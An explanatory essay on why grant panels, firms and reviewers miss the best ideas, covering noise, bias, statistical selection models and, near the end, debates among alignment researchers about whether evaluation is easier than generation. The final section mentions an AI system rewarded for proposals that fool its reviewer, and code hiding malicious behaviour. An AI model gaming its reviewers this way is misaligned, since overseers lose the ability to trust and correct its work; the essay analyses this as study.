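# Why people fail to recognise the best ideas when they are shown them

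## What it means to miss the best idea

Most organisations have more ideas than they can pursue, so they must choose. Grant panels choose among research proposals, journals among manuscripts, firms among products and employers among candidates. Research on how well they choose comes from psychology, economics, management and the study of science, and much of it concerns groups that are shown an excellent idea and pass it over. The number of ideas alone makes choosing hard. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, cite an estimate that executives go through more than 3,000 ideas, on average, for each commercial success. They also report that the US National Institutes of Health funds fewer than one in six applications.

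Suppose a panel has 100 proposals and money for five. The applicants have already generated the ideas, so the panel has to evaluate them (judge how good each one is) and then select which to fund. If nobody wrote the best proposal, the panel can't find it, however carefully it reads. If somebody wrote it and the reviewers ranked it fortieth, evaluation failed. If they ranked it first but the panel didn't fund it, because the chair wanted to spread the money across departments or one member objected loudly enough, selection failed. In *Innovating with Generative AI*, a paper on how firms develop new products, De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish ideation from screening. They add that the search is for outliers, since a single exceptional idea is worth more than dozens of average ones.

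Suppose that two of the panel's five choices belong in the true top five of the 100 proposals. The other three choices are false positives, proposals that did not deserve a grant. The three top-five proposals that the panel rejected or overlooked are false negatives. The errors come in pairs because the number of grants is fixed, so each undeserving winner takes a place from a better proposal. The panel still classified 94 of the 100 proposals correctly, and it would have classified 90 correctly even if it had missed all five of the best. A high overall rate of correct decisions is therefore very weak evidence that a group finds its best ideas.

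Management researchers call the same mistakes omission errors and commission errors. *Missed chances and unfulfilled hopes* (Kumar and Operti, 2023) illustrates both with examples from the mobile phone industry. Motorola developed camera technology for phones before its competitors but failed to see its value, and it suffered severe losses after Sanyo launched the first camera phone in the United States. (An executive of the chipmaker STMicroelectronics described the early camera work in a 2016 speech.) Nokia kept its Symbian operating system although iOS and Android were better, and lost its market lead.

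Errors of judgement also differ in their pattern. In *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the example of a shooting range, where shots that scatter widely around the bull's-eye are noisy and shots that cluster tightly in the wrong place are biased. If a proposal is worth 8 out of 10, four reviewers who give it 6, 10, 7 and 9 are noisy, but their average is 8. Four who give it 6, 5, 7 and 6 share a bias, and adding forty reviewers with the same bias would leave the average at 6. Averaging more judgements reduces noise, at a rate that can be calculated in simple models, but it doesn't remove bias. Some variation between judges is harmless or even useful, which is why Sibony, in an interview with McKinsey Quarterly, defined noise as *unwanted* variability. His example was two doctors who give different diagnoses, at least one of whom must be wrong.

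Reliability is how much separate judges, or repeated runs of the same process, agree. Validity is how closely their judgements track actual quality. If two panels read the same 100 proposals and pick the same five, the process looks reliable, but both panels may have marked down the best proposal for the same bad reason.

### The criterion problem

The example so far has relied on a true order, which no real panel has. To say that a group missed the best idea, a researcher needs a criterion, meaning an independent measure of quality to check the group's judgement against. The group must also have lacked this criterion, or it would have used it. Boudreau and colleagues call this a "deep and fundamental challenge" because nobody observes the true quality of a research proposal, and it is hard to infer even after the research is done. Boudreau (2026), in *Field Experiments in the Science of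 Science*, extends the point to finished manuscripts. Completing a study shows that the authors could carry it out, but it may take years of replication and criticism to settle whether the result is valid, general or important.

Researchers have used several imperfect criteria for the best idea, and the clearest is a provable answer. An experimenter can give a group an arithmetic or logic problem with a known solution and see whether the group adopts that solution when one member proposes it. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute on handing safety research over to AI systems, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call such tasks "crisp", meaning that success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. The drawback is that people convene panels mostly for questions without a known answer, and a group that handles logic puzzles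 well may still handle research proposals badly.

Measured outcomes come closer to what panels care about, such as whether the product sold, the drug worked, or the funded project led to any publications. But outcomes depend on luck, the skill of the people who carried out the idea and the money behind it, as well as on the idea's merit. In *External Tests of Peer Review Validity Via Impact Measures*, a review of attempts to check grant decisions against later results, Gallo and Glisson (2018) point out that when funded applicants outperform unfunded ones, the panel may have chosen well, or the grant itself may have made the difference. Some researchers construct a standard where none exists. Kumar and Operti used indicators of patent quality to work out which patents a firm should have renewed, and counted each departure as an error. The count's accuracy depends on the indicators, and a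 firm may have had sound reasons that no indicator captures.

For products, designs and creative work, researchers often judge ideas by audience response, meaning ratings, votes or what people say they would buy. De Freitas and colleagues point out that people construct preferences when asked rather than holding fixed ones, so their answers shift with the framing, their mood and the alternatives on show. Audience response is least reliable for the most original ideas, because people struggle to want what they have never encountered. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of the touchscreen phone, which consumers in 2006 could not have asked for.

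Science has citations, which are plentiful and easy to count. But Gallo and Glisson note that citations also rise with the number of co-authors and the prestige of the journal, and depend on whether the results were positive or negative. Gallo and Glisson also quote critics who argue that exaggerated or invalid results often collect more citations than sound ones. The scientists who cite a paper come from the same community as the reviewers who judged it, so a prejudice shared by the whole field would lower both the reviewers' score and the citations, making the reviewers look accurate.

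Repeated evaluation needs no outside measure of quality, because a researcher sends the same proposal to two panels and compares the verdicts. Kahneman and colleagues liken this to looking at the back of a target, where the scatter of the holes is visible but the bull's-eye is not. The method therefore cannot detect bias. Boudreau argues that two reviewers can disagree for good reasons, since specialists with different training notice different features of the same submission. Studies that resubmit old work, Boudreau adds, show that verdicts are unstable but not why.

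A similar method scores judgements by how often they agree with those of experts. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) uses 92 pairs of AI safety proposals to test whether AI models can tell which proposal in each pair experienced researchers prefer. A model that matched the researchers perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes they share.

Each criterion fails in its own way, so a finding deserves more trust when it holds under several. Some studies can do without a criterion, as Boudreau and colleagues did when they randomly assigned evaluators to grant proposals and examined what affected the scores.

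### Why false negatives go unnoticed

A few years later, the panel can look up what its five funded projects produced, but most of the 95 rejected proposals have left nothing to compare them with. De Freitas and colleagues describe failures of screening as "by construction, invisible", because a firm does not build the ideas it turns down. The same problem arises whenever a decision prevents the outcome that would test it. For example, a judge who keeps a defendant in jail until trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court.

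Boudreau and colleagues cite an older estimate that researchers abandon between one-third and one-half of rejected proposals, along with the line of research behind them. The rest may find funding elsewhere, and a few become well-known stories about discoveries that experts rejected. Those stories prove that false negatives happen, but they cannot show how often, because they come only from ideas that survived. When researchers leave a field after being refused funding, whatever they might have found is, according to The Scientist's *Peer Review Failures*, "as incalculable as the potential discoveries of buried soldiers".

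Selectors hardly ever see how the people they rejected would have done. *Belief in the unstructured interview* (Dana, Dawes and Peterson, 2013), which sets out to explain why people keep trusting free-form interviews that predict little, describes an exception. In 1979, an act of the legislature required the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had first rejected largely on impressions from such interviews. Its teachers could then compare these students with the ones the school had originally chosen.

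Without such evidence, selectors can grow more confident with very little to justify it. *Why don't they learn*, a commentary on hiring, suggests that managers who hear nothing more about the candidates they rejected probably assume they were right, and so build up a long record of apparently correct decisions. How much harm this does is open to dispute. In the experiments behind *Constructivist Coding*, people who learned a simple decision task from selective feedback performed no worse as a result. They filled in the missing experience from what they knew about the task in general. A grant panel may have much less general knowledge to draw on.

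The imbalance also affects what organisations guard against. In *Managing open innovation*, Chesbrough observes that most companies' policies consciously limit false positives in early-stage projects, while few companies try to limit false negatives. This is understandable, since a manager must account for a failed project and its budget, but nobody has to account for a project that never started. According to earlier work that Kumar and Operti summarise, however, hierarchical approval lets fewer poor projects through but also stops more good ones, while spreading the power to approve has the opposite effect.

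### Three proposed causes

One explanation is that the claims are hard to test. A program either runs or crashes, so anyone who has a working one can show the others that it works. Demonstrability is the degree to which someone who has the right answer can show that it is right, and much of what panels judge has little of it. Bowkis and colleagues count many research tasks as hard to supervise, meaning that the tasks lack clear evaluation criteria and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. According to Boudreau, reviewers seldom rerun the work. They ask instead whether it looks plausible, rigorous and coherent, and they answer from the existing knowledge that the work is trying to change. If this explanation is right, even fair and unhurried judges will miss good ideas, but they should miss fewer where an easy and decisive test exists.

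Bias, by contrast, pushes judgements in one direction, so a group keeps losing the same sort of idea, and adding more judges of the same kind doesn't help. One possible source is self-interest, as when a reviewer marks down a rival or favours work that brings attention to the reviewer's own speciality. Boudreau and colleagues distinguish this from ordinary cognitive limits, which can lead a reviewer with nothing at stake to misread an idea from outside the established way of thinking. The bias that researchers discuss most in this connection is the novelty penalty, where reviewers rate an idea lower than an equally good one because it departs from what is established. This penalty is hard to demonstrate because unusual proposals may really fail more often, so a low score is evidence of it only if the researcher has some independent measure of the proposal's quality.

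The remaining possible cause is limited evaluation capacity, the shortage of time, attention and expertise for judging. Spending twenty minutes on each of the 100 proposals takes a reviewer more than thirty-three hours, and twenty minutes is not long to judge an unfamiliar idea. Expertise is also limited, since no scientist has mastered more than a small part of a modern field. Overloaded judges may fall back on cues such as polish or the reputation of the source. De Freitas and colleagues argue that overload does not itself bias people against novelty but makes them rely more on shortcuts that do. Limited capacity and bias are therefore hard to separate in practice. If capacity is the main problem, giving judges fewer candidates or more time should help a good deal, but a prejudice that remains when judges have enough time needs a different remedy.

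### The assumption that good ideas win

Many people would doubt that there is much to explain, because they assume that the best ideas win acceptance once people have heard them. Boudreau and colleagues set out to challenge this popular picture of a "marketplace for ideas", but it has some support. Bowkis and colleagues think individual scientific judgement is consistently unreliable, yet they grant that science has generally progressed, because researchers build on hypotheses, find that some of them fail, and revise. They expect this correction to work well where testing is easy, as in physics, and less well in fields such as psychology. After reviewing randomised experiments inside working review systems, Boudreau rejects the view that peer review is highly ineffective and describes it as an institution that functions under tight constraints.

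Still, the success of the ideas people now admire is weak evidence that the marketplace of ideas works. Nearly all of them are ideas that gained acceptance, and a world that had lost a tenth of its good ideas might look much the same to its inhabitants as one that had lost none. The marketplace picture also blurs the difference between a field and a funding panel. A field can return to an idea over decades, as new evidence comes in and new people take it up, but a panel that can fund five applicants meets only once, and an applicant it turns down may have no other funder.

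## Models of choosing from imperfect scores

A panel that meets once has to choose from scores that contain errors. Statisticians and economists have built simple models of this situation, which give a rough idea of how much quality a panel should expect to lose, even when its members are fair and competent, and which changes would help.

### More ideas or more reviews

Let q stand for the true quality of an idea, and suppose that q follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An average idea has quality 0, and about one idea in 44 is better than 2. Each reviewer gives the idea a score equal to q plus a random error with variance 4, so a single reviewer's errors are twice as spread out as the differences in quality that the reviewer is trying to detect. If k reviewers read the idea and the panel averages their scores, the errors partly cancel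 and their variance falls to 4/k. The correlation between average score and true quality is then

r = 1/√(1 + 4/k),

which is 0.45 for one reviewer, 0.85 for ten and 0.91 for twenty.

The panel picks the idea with the highest average score. Let m be the expected quality of the best of N ideas, which is the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. Average scores have a standard deviation of 1/r, compared with 1 for quality, so the expected value of the highest average score is m/r. Only a fraction r² of the variance in average scores comes from quality, and the rest is luck, so an idea with an average score of s has an expected quality of r²s. The expected quality of the panel's choice is therefore r² × m/r, or r × m.

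There is no exact formula for m, according to Gwern's web essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, but computers can calculate it as accurately as a panel would want. John D. Cook's blog post *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) tabulates the expected gap between the highest and lowest of N draws. By symmetry, m is half this gap, or 2.25 for 50 ideas and 2.51 for 100. Adding more ideas soon raises m only slightly, since m cannot exceed the square root of twice the natural logarithm of N.

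Now give the panel 1,000 reviews to spend, divided equally among however many ideas it considers.

| Ideas | Reviews per idea | Correlation r | Expected quality of the best idea | Expected quality of the idea chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.91 | 2.25 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.85 | 2.51 | 2.12 |
| 200 | 5 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 2.05 |
| 500 | 2 | 0.58 | 3.04 | 1.75 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.45 | 3.24 | 1.45 |

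Doubling the number of ideas from 50 to 100 slightly improves the panel's choice. Beyond 100 ideas, the best idea keeps improving but the panel's choice gets worse, because each idea receives too few reviews. A panel with 1,000 ideas would choose better if it discarded 900 at random and reviewed the other 100 ten times each than if it reviewed every idea once.

It could do better still by distributing its reviews unevenly. Suppose it gives 400 ideas one review each, then gives ten more to each of the 60 that scored highest. This also uses 1,000 reviews, but the expected quality of the winner rises to roughly 2.4. A single review is too noisy to pick a winner but good enough to discard many weak ideas.

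Even with 100 ideas and ten reviews of each, the panel will probably miss the best idea. In Gwern's simulations, r has to reach about 0.91 before the top-scoring of 100 ideas has an even chance of being the best, which in this example would take 19 or 20 reviews per idea. For any fixed r below 1, the chance falls towards 1/N as the number of ideas grows. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* warns against reading too much into this, because the winner can still be excellent. Here the panel's choice is on average 0.39 standard deviations below the best idea (2.51 minus 2.12), which matters a great deal if the best idea is worth many times more than the runner-up.

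### Errors that reviewers share

So far we have assumed that reviewers' errors are independent. If the reviewers all trained in the same methods, they might overrate and underrate the same ideas. We can model this by giving each idea an additional error, with variance 1, that is the same in every reviewer's score. With 100 ideas and ten reviews each, r then drops from 0.85 to 0.65, and the expected quality of the winner falls from 2.12 to 1.62.

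With the shared error, even an unlimited number of reviewers could not raise r above 0.71 or the winner's expected quality above 1.77, whereas without it they would find the best idea every time. Shared error also changes how the panel should divide its 1,000 reviews. Reviewing 200 ideas five times each now gives a slightly better expected winner than reviewing 100 ideas ten times each (1.64 against 1.62), because the extra reviews of each idea mostly repeat the same mistake.

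Scoring errors affect a panel's choice only when they differ between ideas. If every reviewer marked every proposal two points too low, the ranking would stay the same and the panel would choose the same proposals.

Shared error is hard to detect because it makes reviewers agree more. In the original example, two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.20. Adding the shared error raises this to 0.33, even though it makes each reviewer less accurate. A panel that took all its agreement as a sign of accuracy would estimate a correlation of 0.91 between the average of ten reviews and true quality, when the real figure is 0.65.

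### The Condorcet jury theorem

Judges who vote yes or no face the same problem. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority vote becomes more reliable as the group grows, and approaches certainty, if the members are equally competent, err independently, and are each more likely than not to be right. If each member is right 60% of the time, a majority vote among 11 members is right about 75% of the time, and among 101 members about 98%.

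The weak point is the assumption that voters err independently, because they can err together even when they don't talk to one another and the ballot is secret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) lists several common causes of such errors, including shared evidence, shared concepts and methods, and even a hot or noisy room. Reviewers of a research proposal, for example, all read the same document, and most learned their field from the same textbooks.

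If these common causes are held fixed, so that only cases with the same evidence, background and conditions are compared, voters' remaining errors may well be independent. But when the shared evidence is misleading, each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, which violates the theorem's other condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence, and gives a revised theorem that allows for it. Under it, large groups still do better than small ones, but their accuracy approaches a limit set by how often the evidence supports the right answer.

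Suppose the evidence is sound for 80% of proposals and misleading for the rest, and each reviewer judges correctly 70% of the time when it is sound and 30% of the time when it is misleading. A single reviewer is then right in 62% of cases, a majority of 11 in about 75%, and a majority of thousands in 80%. Although larger panels are more accurate on average, they are also more likely to reject good ideas that look bad. A single reviewer has a 30% chance of recognising such an idea, but a panel of 11 has only an 8% chance.

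Dietrich and Spiekermann (2019), in *Jury Theorems*, conclude that the claim that huge groups are infallible depends on unjustified premises, but the claim that larger groups are more reliable does not. The second claim still assumes that new members are about as competent as existing ones. If one specialist is right 90% of the time and the organisation adds two generalists who are each right 60% of the time, the majority of the three is right only 79% of the time, because the generalists can outvote the specialist. Enlarging a panel can therefore easily make its decisions worse when few people understand the topic.

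Discussion before the vote lets members pool what they know, which is most useful when they started with different information. But it also exposes them to more of the same influences, which makes their votes less independent.

### The optimizer's curse

The winning idea is usually worse than its score suggests, even when no reviewer is optimistic. Smith and Winkler named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and traced it to the act of choosing. The top-scoring idea has usually come top partly because it is good and partly because the errors in its score happened to be favourable. In the example with 100 ideas and ten reviews each, the winner has an average score of 2.97 but an expected quality of 2.12. With 1,000 ideas and one review each, the winner's score is 7.25 and its expected quality is only 1.45.

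The effect also appears with far fewer options. Smith and Winkler simulated a choice between three alternatives, with an error of standard deviation 1 in each estimate. When all three are equally good, the chosen alternative falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. As the true values move apart, the decision-maker picks the best alternative more often and the shortfall shrinks. When the alternatives are one standard deviation apart, the decision-maker chooses correctly 73% of the time and should expect a shortfall of 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 because of a simulation error, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*.

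Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate towards the average before using it, with larger adjustments for noisier estimates. In the model of ideas and reviewers, this means multiplying each average score by r². If every idea has had the same number of reviews, the adjustment changes the values the panel should expect but not the ranking. If some ideas have had fewer reviews than others, it can also change which idea the panel should choose. Suppose one idea has a single review with a score of 4, and another has ten reviews averaging 1.5. The adjusted values are 0.8 and 1.07, so the panel should prefer the second idea despite its lower raw score. Ranking by raw scores favours the ideas the panel has examined least, and a better-studied idea that loses its place as a result is a false negative.

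To make this adjustment, the panel must know roughly how noisy the scores are and how much the ideas truly differ. If it knows neither, it can ask new reviewers to score the winner, because their scores will not repeat the luck in the original ones. A related technique, cross-fitting, uses one part of the data to choose an option and another to estimate its value. *Valuing Winners* (2026) compares several methods and finds that cross-fitting works best when the options are similar, while methods that repeatedly resample the data often do well when the options differ moderately. Rescoring the winner corrects the panel's expectations of it but does not recover a better idea that the panel has already rejected.

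Companies meet the same effect when they test several versions of a web page or a price and keep whichever sold most. *The Winner's Curse in Data-Driven Decision-Making*, a marketing paper, proves that choosing by estimated effect leads to systematic overestimates of the chosen option's value. In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, the writer recalls publishing a similar analysis with colleagues a year after Smith and Winkler, under the title "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees". It received three citations in 20 years, and the writer suspects that the dull title was part of the reason.

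### Hierarchies and polyarchies

Organisations can also change which mistakes they make by changing who has to approve a project. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares two extreme arrangements. In a hierarchy, a project goes ahead only if every level approves it. In a polyarchy, one decision-maker's approval is enough, as when an inventor can take an idea from one investor to the next.

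Suppose two judges assess 100 projects, ten good and 90 bad, and each judge independently reaches the right verdict 80% of the time. In a hierarchy, both judges must approve a project, so a good one is accepted 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and a bad one 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2). In a polyarchy, one approval is enough, so a good project is accepted 96% of the time (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) and a bad one 36% of the time (1 − 0.8 × 0.8).

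| Arrangement | Good projects accepted (of 10) | Bad projects accepted (of 90) | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 8.0 | 18.0 | 100 |
| Hierarchy of two | 6.4 | 3.6 | 126 |
| Polyarchy of two | 9.6 | 32.4 | 174 |
| Two hierarchies of two, either of which can approve | 8.7 | 7.1 | 236 |

Neither two-judge arrangement is better in general. Switching from the hierarchy to the polyarchy adds 3.2 good projects and 28.8 bad ones, so it is worthwhile only if a good project gains more than nine times what a bad one loses. Nine is a high ratio for a firm choosing which factory to build, but it may be quite low for someone funding small pilot studies, one of which could open up a new field.

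The bottom row of the table shows that an organisation with enough judges can reduce both errors at once. In an earlier paper, *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that enough decision-makers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly however fallible each was, provided that their decisions were better than random. The obstacle is the number of readings this would take. The two hierarchies in the table need more than twice as many readings as a single judge and still reject more than one good project in ten.

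The calculation also depends on the judges making independent errors. If they always make the same mistakes, the hierarchy and the polyarchy both perform like a single judge, and an inventor gains nothing by going to a second investor. A polyarchy protects good ideas only to the extent that its members think differently. It also needs enough money to fund every project it accepts, and a panel with five grants cannot accept 42 projects. For that reason, polyarchies in practice are mostly separate funders with separate budgets.

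### Information cascades

Judges who begin with different views can lose their independence by watching one another. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons correctly. An informational cascade begins when it becomes rational for people to copy earlier decisions regardless of their own information.

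Suppose that Ana, Ben and Carla judge a proposal in turn. Before anyone reads it, the proposal is as likely to be good as bad. Each judge forms a private impression that is right two times in three, and sees the earlier decisions but not the reasons for them. The proposal is good, but Ana and then Ben form unfavourable impressions and reject it. The chance that both impressions are wrong is 1/3 × 1/3, or 1/9.

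Carla has a favourable impression of the proposal, but she can infer that Ana and Ben both had unfavourable ones, which together make the odds 4 to 1 against it. Her own impression halves those odds to 2 to 1 against, so she rejects it. She would also have rejected it with an unfavourable impression, so the next judge learns nothing from her decision. That judge, like Carla, can learn only from Ana's and Ben's rejections and makes the same choice, as does everyone after. A hundred people might reject the proposal because the first two had mistaken impressions.

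If Ana and Ben had disagreed, their decisions would have cancelled out and Carla would have been in the same position as Ana (assuming that a judge who sees the odds as even follows their own impression). With such restarts included, a good proposal ends up in a cascade of rejections one time in five, however many judges are waiting. If 11 judges had instead voted without seeing each other's decisions, the majority would have rejected it about 12% of the time, and adding more judges would have reduced the risk further.

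Cascades are also fragile. Since the hundred rejections contain only two impressions' worth of evidence, one favourable result from a test that is right 90% of the time would move the odds from 4 to 1 against the proposal to 9 to 4 in favour. But people would change their minds only if they realised how little evidence the rejections contain. Someone who took ten of them for independent opinions would put the odds at 1,024 to 1 against, and would dismiss the favourable result as a fluke.

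A later review, *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), notes that learning from others can also combine information efficiently. Carla's problem was that she saw only Ana's and Ben's decisions. If they had passed on their impressions too, and every later judge had done the same, the group would eventually have got the answer right. The next judge of a manuscript or a start-up often hears that two journals or two investors rejected it without learning their reasons.

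### Where real selection differs

The models leave out many things, some of which would change their results. The assumption that quality follows a normal distribution makes extraordinary ideas very rare. If such ideas are more common than that, and reviewers can see how extraordinary they are, the best idea may be so much better than the rest that moderate noise cannot hide it. But if the maximum score is 10, reviewers have no room to record the difference between an excellent idea and one that is ten times better.

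The table of 1,000 reviews also assumes that additional ideas are as good on average as the original 50, which may not be true. *The Best Idea*, a study by Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich of how groups should organise brainstorming, treats the number of ideas, their average quality, the variance in their quality and the group's ability to tell them apart as four separate influences on the best idea selected. A call for proposals that attracts many weak applications lowers the average, so extra ideas stop helping sooner. Attracting stranger applications may raise the variance, and a larger variance makes the best idea better and the differences in quality easier to see.

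In the model, shared errors are as likely to raise a good idea's score as to lower it. A novelty penalty would mainly lower the scores of unusual ideas, so if the best ideas are often unusual, the harm is greater than the calculation suggests. For example, an idea of quality 2.5 might compete with 99 others for five grants, with ten reviews for each idea. If its average score is also 2.5, typically only one or two others will score higher, so it would win a grant. If a novelty penalty takes one point off its score, about ten others will score higher and it will not be funded.

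The model also fixes the noise in each review at an illustrative variance of 4. Real reviewers tire and hurry, so a reviewer with 50 proposals may judge each one less accurately than a reviewer with five. If so, large numbers of ideas do more damage than the table shows. Researchers have studied this possibility in records of crowded fields.

In the model, each additional reviewer gives an independent estimate of the idea's true quality. This is plausible when reviewers can run the program, check the proof or repeat the measurement. When they can only read the same proposal and judge whether it sounds convincing, they share much of their error because it comes from the proposal itself, so a tenth reviewer adds very little.

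## When ideas are hard to test

Many people expect judging work to be easier than producing it. A diner can tell that a soup is too salty without being able to cook one. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's team on alignment (research that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that evaluation is easier than generation in formal problems, sports, consumer products, most jobs and academic research. Buyers can compare smartphones they could never build, and a conference paper that took more than 1,000 hours to write may get about 12 hours of review.

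Judging an idea can be hard even when it is easier than producing it, and in some fields it may not be easier at all. Panels can therefore miss good ideas without being biased or overworked.

### Problems with quick checks

The best support for Leike's principle comes from computer science. Someone looking for two smaller numbers that multiply to 1,022,117 might try the primes in order, rejecting 168 of them before reaching 1,009. Someone given the answer, 1,009 × 1,013, can check it with one multiplication.

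Computer scientists count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. For a problem with 50 items, the square is 2,500 steps, whereas trying every combination takes more than a quadrillion. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, since a checker can ignore the proof and solve the problem itself. The open question, as Cook (2024) explains in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, is whether a computer can also solve every NP problem in polynomial time.

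Most computer scientists think that P, the class of problems that can be solved quickly, is smaller than NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. If they are right, there are many problems for which checking a solution is much easier than finding one, as people who do sudoku would expect. But NP excludes problems whose solutions are slow to check, so it can't show that solutions in general are quick to check.

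Even for problems in NP, recognising a good solution can be much easier than recognising the best one. A driver can prove that a route through 50 towns is shorter than 1,000 km by adding up the distances. Nobody knows a quick general way to prove that no shorter route exists. A panel choosing among 100 proposals avoids this difficulty because it only has to compare them with each other, but the difficulty returns if the panel considers holding back money for something better.

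### A program that halts

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues that people who appeal to NP in this way draw too broad a conclusion. They start from the widely held belief that P and NP differ, and infer that verification is easier than generation. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so they can infer at most that verification is easier than generation *when verification is easy*. Wentworth's counterexample to the general claim is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops running. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and ends will do, but deciding whether an arbitrary program halts is impossible in general.

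The proof that no program can correctly determine whether every program halts goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. Suppose someone had a checker that could read any program and report correctly whether it halts. A programmer could then write a program that gives its own text to the checker, then loops forever if the checker predicts that it will halt, and halts if the checker predicts that it will loop forever. The checker is wrong about this program either way, so no checker can be right about every program.

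Several replies to Wentworth point out that his two tasks are not evenly matched, because the writer chooses one program while the checker has to handle all of them. In practice, a reviewer only needs to check the program at hand, and can return it if it is too tangled to follow. One commenter compares this to ordering a pile of sand more than six inches tall. If the pile that arrives is 6.0000001 inches tall, the customer can ask for a taller pile instead of finding a better ruler. A writer who wants approval can likewise stick to programs that obviously halt.

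On this view, the example matters only if some particular program is easier to write than to check. It takes a few lines to write a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first one that is not the sum of two primes. Nobody, including its author, knows whether it halts, because nobody knows whether such a number exists. So the author has not produced a program that they know will halt.

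Ideas are harder to test when the producer knows something the checker does not. Leike grants that it is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog but very difficult to tell whether some scrambled data contain one. The producer can remove the difficulty by handing over the key. When Leike brought up such exceptions in a talk (*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*), an audience member pointed out that digital signatures work the other way round, since they are hard to forge without the secret key but anyone can verify them. How easily an idea can be demonstrated therefore depends partly on what its author can hand over with it.

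A reviewer who returns every program that is hard to follow guards against bad ones, but also rejects good ones that their authors cannot make simpler. A good but unfamiliar theory may be rejected for the same reason if its argument is long and depends on concepts that the reviewers have not learned.

One side of the discussion argued that a dishonest producer can search for the case a reviewer will get wrong, because the reviewer has to cope with whatever arrives. It said papers are easier to review than to write only because reviewers are free to miss things, and that if missing an error carried a death sentence, hardly anyone would feel competent to review. The other side answered that nobody would feel competent to write papers under that penalty either. It added that a security hole in a program can be extremely hard to find, but a correct report of one is usually easy to check because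 the finder can demonstrate the attack.

The pessimists also argued that if people could not recognise some flaws even when a critic pointed them out, they would mostly fail to notice that such flaws existed, so the lack of known examples proves little. This resembles the problem of invisible false negatives. The optimists suggested looking at cases where the truth eventually comes out, such as a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code. They claimed that laypeople can recognise the trick fairly quickly once someone explains it.

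This is decent evidence that critics can help reviewers avoid false positives. It is weaker evidence that they can help reviewers avoid false negatives, because one successful attack proves a program insecure, but no single demonstration proves that a program is secure or that a research proposal will pay off.

### Refrigerators and contracted code

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth doubts that solutions are generally easy to verify, a view he attributes to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He extends this doubt to ordinary shopping. He thinks that if he picked something in his house at random, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, and researched it in depth, he would usually find faults that he had not noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers don't notice these faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. A commenter reported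 the opposite, that learning more about popular products mostly revealed clever features. Both claims rest only on impressions.

Another critic objected that hidden faults in a refrigerator count against the principle only if finding them is harder than building a better refrigerator. That is a fair defence of the principle as Leike words it. But a buyer or a grant panel will still choose badly if they cannot see the faults, no matter how much harder it would have been to build the thing themselves.

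Wentworth also says that he could not write down a test for which refrigerator best serves his long-term values. One reply distinguishes two difficulties that people often confuse. Some questions have a known test that takes too long or costs too much. For others, nobody can describe a procedure that would answer the question even with unlimited computing power. More reviewers and more money relieve the first difficulty, a shortage of evaluation capacity, but they don't help with the second until someone works out what to test.

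Some properties of software are easier to check than others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei observes that a site like Instagram takes engineers years to build, but checking whether it works properly is quick. Wentworth imagines receiving a large piece of code from a contractor and asking whether it does what he wants and has no security holes. Mathematical proofs can in principle settle both questions, but he would first have to state exactly what he wants in a formal language. He expects this to take at least as much work as writing the code, and a security expert would still distrust the proof's assumptions. Wei and Wentworth can both be right, because a quick look at a site shows whether the pages load but not whether an attacker could steal the passwords.

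Sometimes even the outcome does not show whether an idea was good. In another of Wentworth's examples, 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, which fails if any part is faulty. When it fails, a worker who made one connector does not know whether the connector was good, and finding out would be a large project of its own.

### Judging proposals for alignment

Leike's principle matters most to his own plan for alignment. In *Alignment MVP*, he proposes building AI systems that do alignment research for people to evaluate. He finds it much easier to tell whether an alignment idea is promising than to come up with a good one, and asks what the best of 100 or 1,000,000 ideas from a future language model would look like. The post also appeared as *A minimal viable product for alignment* on a forum for alignment researchers, where readers argued over whether anyone could recognise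 the best of those ideas.

Wentworth objected that a system rewarded for proposals that look promising to a reviewer is also rewarded for proposals that fool the reviewer. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once people or machines aim at it. One reply was that the problem's size depends on the field. In mathematics, physics and computer science, recognising good work is far easier than producing it, while in some other fields evaluating work depends entirely on complicated judgements. Alignment seemed to lie somewhere in between.

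Wentworth agreed that fields differ. He argued that evaluation is easy where researchers have found precise formulations of the things they care about, and that alignment does not have them yet. His critic thought this only raised the same question about the formulations, because people can recognise a good formulation much more easily than they can invent one.

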